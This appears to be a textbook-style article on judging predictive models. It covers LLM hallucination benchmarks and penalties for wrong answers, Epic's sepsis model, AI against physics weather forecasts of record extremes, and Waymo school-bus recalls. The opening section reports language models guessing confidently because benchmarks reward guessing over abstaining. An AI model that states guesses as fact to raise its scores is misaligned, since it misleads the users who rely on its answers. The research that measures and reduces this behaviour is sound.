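A language model can be calibrated and still state falsehoods. Suppose its training text doesn't mention a certain person's birthday. A calibrated model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, because it has no information favoring any of them. But its answer gives one date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader doesn't see the low probability behind it. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a general version of this. Models that predict text well should produce some falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, even under ideal conditions.

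Calibration in this result concerns how often a model writes each text, not the confidence it states in an answer. A model that wrote "I don't know" where its training text would have a date would be worse calibrated in this sense, but more useful. Because a model can *abstain*, or decline to answer, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

Models may keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward it. In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost every question, and more than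 three quarters of its answers are wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

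p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Probability of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
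| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this change because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

A developer who looks only at accuracy may reject a change that reduces errors. In one experiment, four leading models from 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether their two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers were right.

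### Objections and tests of the remedy

Guessing raises accuracy scores, but we can't tell from this argument how much of the guessing those scores cause. Some false answers have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model that spells words out before answering gets it right, so the first model needed a better way to count. Penalizing wrong answers also helps only if the model's confidence is fairly accurate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will still answer, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

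Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it abstain when it is unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave eleven leading models questions from three benchmarks in arithmetic, medicine and science. The models were allowed to abstain and were told that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. They typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed this. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time loses about nine points per question, while one that always abstains loses nothing.

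Including the penalty in training worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, it got 11.4% of the test problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got only 6.25% wrong and still got 87.6% right, about one percentage point less than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems. Too high a penalty can make a model useless. Another model, trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

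These results support the view that how readily a model guesses depends on what its training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. Training one model to adapt to whatever penalty a question states has worked less well. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of penalties, stating the current penalty each time. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than models trained for one particular penalty.

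### How often leading models guess

One way to measure guessing is to ask a model about things that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 language models were asked to classify 200 microbes with invented names and could answer "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models still classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest rate, so abstaining doesn't require a large model.

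The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing on real facts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models cannot search the web or use other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company's current definition, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

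hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not get right, not the share of all its answers that are false. The following results are for version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. They come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

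| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The differences between developers are another reason to doubt that benchmark scores alone explain guessing, since these developers all face much the same public benchmarks. Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the earlier version of the test. On version 1.1, however, GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra.

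A model with a low rate can also give fewer right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, and it got about 5% of all the questions wrong. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. From that score and its rate of 50%, Opus must have answered about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. Opus is therefore better if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the credit for a right one.

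Other companies may use the same name for a different measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. To compare either figure with the roughly 50% that Artificial Analysis found, we would need to know which questions and which denominator OpenAI used.

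Leaving aside partly correct answers, the figures above imply that about 7% of the answers Carbon gave on this test were wrong, compared with about 21% of Opus's. The questions were hard and the models had no tools, so these percentages do not apply to everyday use.

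## How learned models have performed in use

A model's record in use covers cases that nobody selected for a test. It also covers changes since training, such as a new disease, a hotter summer or different roadworks, which held-out data from the past can't include.

In other respects a record of use is weaker evidence than an experiment. It usually has no control group, so if fewer patients die after a hospital installs a model, something else that changed at the hospital may be the cause. The right answers can take months to arrive, and some never do. People also report only some failures. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review of research on medical devices, lists underreporting, slow detection and missing denominators among the common problems. Without a denominator, the total number of uses, readers can't tell whether ten reported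 failures are ten in a hundred uses or ten in a million.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis occurring in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

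At an alert threshold of 6 on its 100-point scale, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% developed sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

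The model also had a shortcut, like the X-ray models that recognised the hospital. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A later study by Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions made before treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC then fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing.

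Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 visits at four health systems. For each system, the researchers set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

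| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged visits that led to sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The revised model did better than the original at every site. But the same score meant different things at different sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts came in time for only about 42% of all cases there.

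### How the score depends on the evaluation

Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model at nine hospitals without showing doctors its scores. They then labelled the same 198,494 visits by three official definitions of sepsis and compared the same scores with each set of labels. Under the definition used to train the model, there were 5,832 cases and the AUC was 0.89. Under the definition used for American hospital quality reports, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. Under one designed for public health statistics, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85.

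The mix of patients mattered even more. In about two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among the patients it admitted, whom doctors find harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Researchers must also decide what counts as one prediction, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most evaluations use one score per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 31,951 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the study checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to the alerts.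 However, Tuttle and colleagues tested a version without local training. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for single predictions from a locally trained version.

Hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, to spare the staff repeated alerts. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, silencing them for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53. An early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

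None of these evaluations measured whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests it might. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. But the alerts may also have led staff to record milder cases of sepsis. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and staff start recording another 100 milder cases, two of whom die, the death rate falls from 20% to 11% even though nobody's treatment has changed.

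### The same test in a different population

A medical test's *sensitivity* is the share of sick people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose both are 90%, and doctors use the test in two clinics, one where 20% of patients have the disease and one where 2% do. The expected results for 1,000 patients in each clinic are as follows.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
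|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

The test is equally good at both clinics, but a positive result means "probably ill" in the first and "probably healthy" in the second. In general, if p is the share of people who have the disease, the share of positive results that are right is

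sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Many sepsis alerts are false even when the AUC is high, because most of the patients screened don't have sepsis. At MetroHealth, the model cleared 96% of the patients without sepsis, but those patients outnumbered the patients with sepsis by more than fifty to one. The 4% it wrongly flagged therefore outnumbered all the patients who had sepsis.

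A hospital can't simply put its own rate of disease into the formula, because sensitivity and specificity also change with the population. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34. Yet only 14% of alerts were right for the older group, compared with 23% for the younger group. Many older patients have abnormal test results for other reasons, and the model correctly ruled out sepsis in only 68% of those without it, compared with 99% in the younger group.

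### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models now often beat physics-based models on average scores. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether they also beat them at forecasting record-breaking weather, when a good forecast can matter most.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything in the data for the same place and month between 1979 and 2017. The land surface, divided into small cells, had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. (A single heat wave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.)

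Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length. The AI models usually underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The weather model trained without strong storms showed a similar limit.

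*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about heat in 2022. It compared *ensembles*, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Of the heat records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figure was 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, another AI model.

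### Why scoring only the records rewards crying wolf

Suppose the record high at some place is 38°C. On each of many similar days, there is a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 30°C, and nobody can tell in advance which will occur. The table gives the average squared error of three ways to forecast the temperature.

| Forecast | Error over all days | Error on record days only |
|---|---|---|
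| Always 32°C, the average | 16 | 64 |
| Always 40°C | 80 | 0 |
| 40°C on a random fifth of days, otherwise 30°C | 32 | 80 |

A forecaster who predicts 40°C every day is wrong four days out of five, but looks perfect if we count only the days that set a record, because all her false alarms fall on other days. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. A forecaster who knows people will judge her only on disasters has a reason to predict one every day.

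Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues' main comparison had this problem. Its AI models each gave one forecast and had been trained to minimise squared error, so they predict something like the average, 32°C. HRES runs a single simulation of the weather, and that simulation may reach 40°C.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the table single random simulations do worse than the average even on record days. HRES must have had another advantage. It may have predicted extremes too often, or been better at predicting when they would come. The evaluation may also have favoured it, since the data used as the truth for HRES came from the same forecasting system.

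In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts for 2022 in several ways to investigate the conflict. Zhongwei Zhang, one of the team, had also led the earlier study. The following figures come from the 2026 paper's error rates for heat.

| Model | Records predicted per 100 that occurred | Right | False alarms | Records missed |
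|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. It generally scored best when only records that actually occurred were counted. On a score that also counted false alarms, Aurora was generally best, and HRES was worse than all three AI models for forecasts many days ahead. But that score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

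Which ranking is right depends on the user. HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. For people who must use the forecasts unadjusted, HRES is the better choice when a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. People can also adjust the forecasts, for instance by issuing a warning whenever Aurora predicts a temperature within a degree of the record. After correcting each model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, Biegert and colleagues found that the models were roughly equally informative, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the AI models more informative in most settings.

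Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In one check, they varied how readily a forecast counted as predicting a record, and HRES still gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records correctly predicted. In another, they compared only cases where both models had predicted a record, and HRES again did better. These checks are harder to dismiss than the main comparison, but they concern models that give a single forecast, whereas Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles.

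Counting the records that exceeded every forecast has the same weakness as the comparison Wessel and colleagues criticise, because it considers only records that occurred. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of records that exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble from 39–45% to 9–16%, about as low as WeatherNext2's share, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The squared difference between the stated probability of a record and the outcome, averaged over all days, is better evidence. For forecasts three days ahead, this error was 24% lower for WeatherNext2 than for the uncorrected physics ensemble, while the correction lowered the physics ensemble's error by only 14%.

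Even the number of records is uncertain. Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers treat computer reconstructions of the weather as the truth. For 2022, one reconstruction had 622,799 heat records and another had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction with fewer records instead of the one with more. To resolve the disagreement, they checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. There, 62–63% of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 50–52% for the AI models, and the AI models' probabilities were again more accurate.

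A forecaster who wants the probability of record heat has good reason to use an AI ensemble. Someone who relies on a single AI forecast should expect it to underestimate the most extreme heat. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, so their results don't show whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

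In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025 some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped, or began to stop, for such buses and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted the arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and consisted of a software update, which all of them had already received.

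Much of the evidence came from people outside Waymo. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded its cars, and Good Morning America reported that school officials had counted at least 19 violations since August, with no injuries. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator opened its investigation in October after a news report about a single incident. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault affected software from the August 20 release until the November 5 release. A good record with earlier software would therefore not have shown that the August release was safe.

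Nineteen failures can't be converted to a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. The rate would be about 1% if they met 2,000 and about 0.01% if they met 200,000. A driving system also contains more than learned models, so a mistake on the road does not by itself show that a model made a wrong prediction.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars were worse than people at stopping for school buses, because encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of driving and none of the reported cases caused an injury. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey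 the law.

The update may not have ended the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a further incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, along with the earlier ones, and has not yet determined the cause. Waymo's cars have also had trouble in other rare situations. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 cars because some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had again entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

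### What people can monitor before the answers arrive

A hospital can count a model's alerts without knowing which are right. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports such counts for the original Epic model when COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first cases to 21% three weeks after. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

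Part of the increase came from a change in the patients, not in the model. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. With the same number of alerts, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts rose too, by 43%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been right or wrong.

An alert rate can't settle this, as the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity shows. In a population where 2% have the disease, the test flags 11.6% of people. Suppose that one month it flags 18%. The disease may have spread to 10% of people, in which case half the positive results are right and more people need treatment. Or the disease may still affect only 2%, while the test wrongly flags 16.5% of healthy people instead of 10%. In that case only a tenth of the positive results are right, and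 a new test is needed.

An engineer can check a model's inputs for signs of trouble, such as older patients, a change in a laboratory's units, or more missing values. She can also check whether several models have begun to disagree. These checks can show that something has changed, but not whether the predictions are worse. They can also miss a serious failure. If employees come to regard a popular newsletter as spam, the messages and the filter's answers stay the same, but more of those answers are wrong.

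Somebody has to label new cases to measure accuracy. In the example, if doctors examined 100 randomly chosen people the test had flagged, they would quickly learn whether its positive results were right half the time or a tenth of the time. Missed cases are harder to find. If the disease is rare and the test works as it should, only about one in 440 of the people it clears is ill, so doctors would have to examine thousands of them to notice that this proportion had doubled.

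### When predictions change the outcomes

Even labels that arrive later can mislead, because people act on predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that doctors treat patients in response to a warning, which can prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model correctly warns that 100 patients will deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 60 of them. The record will show 60 false alarms, and more effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate.

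Sepsis alerts can cause the opposite error. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as right. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the hospitals began using the new model. This is only some reassurance, because the hospitals were already using alerts from the old model.

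Hospitals can avoid both problems by running a model silently, without showing doctors its warnings, before they start using it. Once the model is in use, running it silently means withholding warnings that doctors may depend on, which is why Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently.

### When to retrain and when to fall back

A single evaluation covers only one period. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes testing models continually by scoring each prediction as soon as its outcome is known. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their five-and-a-half-month study and detected no decline. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan with a review every three months and a new validation if the rate of disease shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. Such limits should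 allow for chance, because testing for a decline every week at the 5% level produces two or three false alarms a year on average, even if nothing changes. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

The right response to a decline in performance depends on its cause. If a laboratory has changed its units, engineers should fix the input. If the disease has only become more or less common, they can often recalculate the probabilities or move the alert threshold without retraining. If the same symptoms now point to a different illness, they have to retrain the model, which means waiting for enough new labelled cases. They also have to test the retrained model, and its training labels may reflect what doctors did in response to the old model.

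While people wait for those cases, or if they don't know the cause, they may need to stop using the model where its mistakes could do serious harm. Michigan's nurses could still look for sepsis without the alerts, and the Austin school district asked for a halt only near schools at certain hours. Stopping requires an alternative that still works. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep funding and running physics-based models alongside the AI ones, and keep comparing the two on the most damaging kinds of weather.
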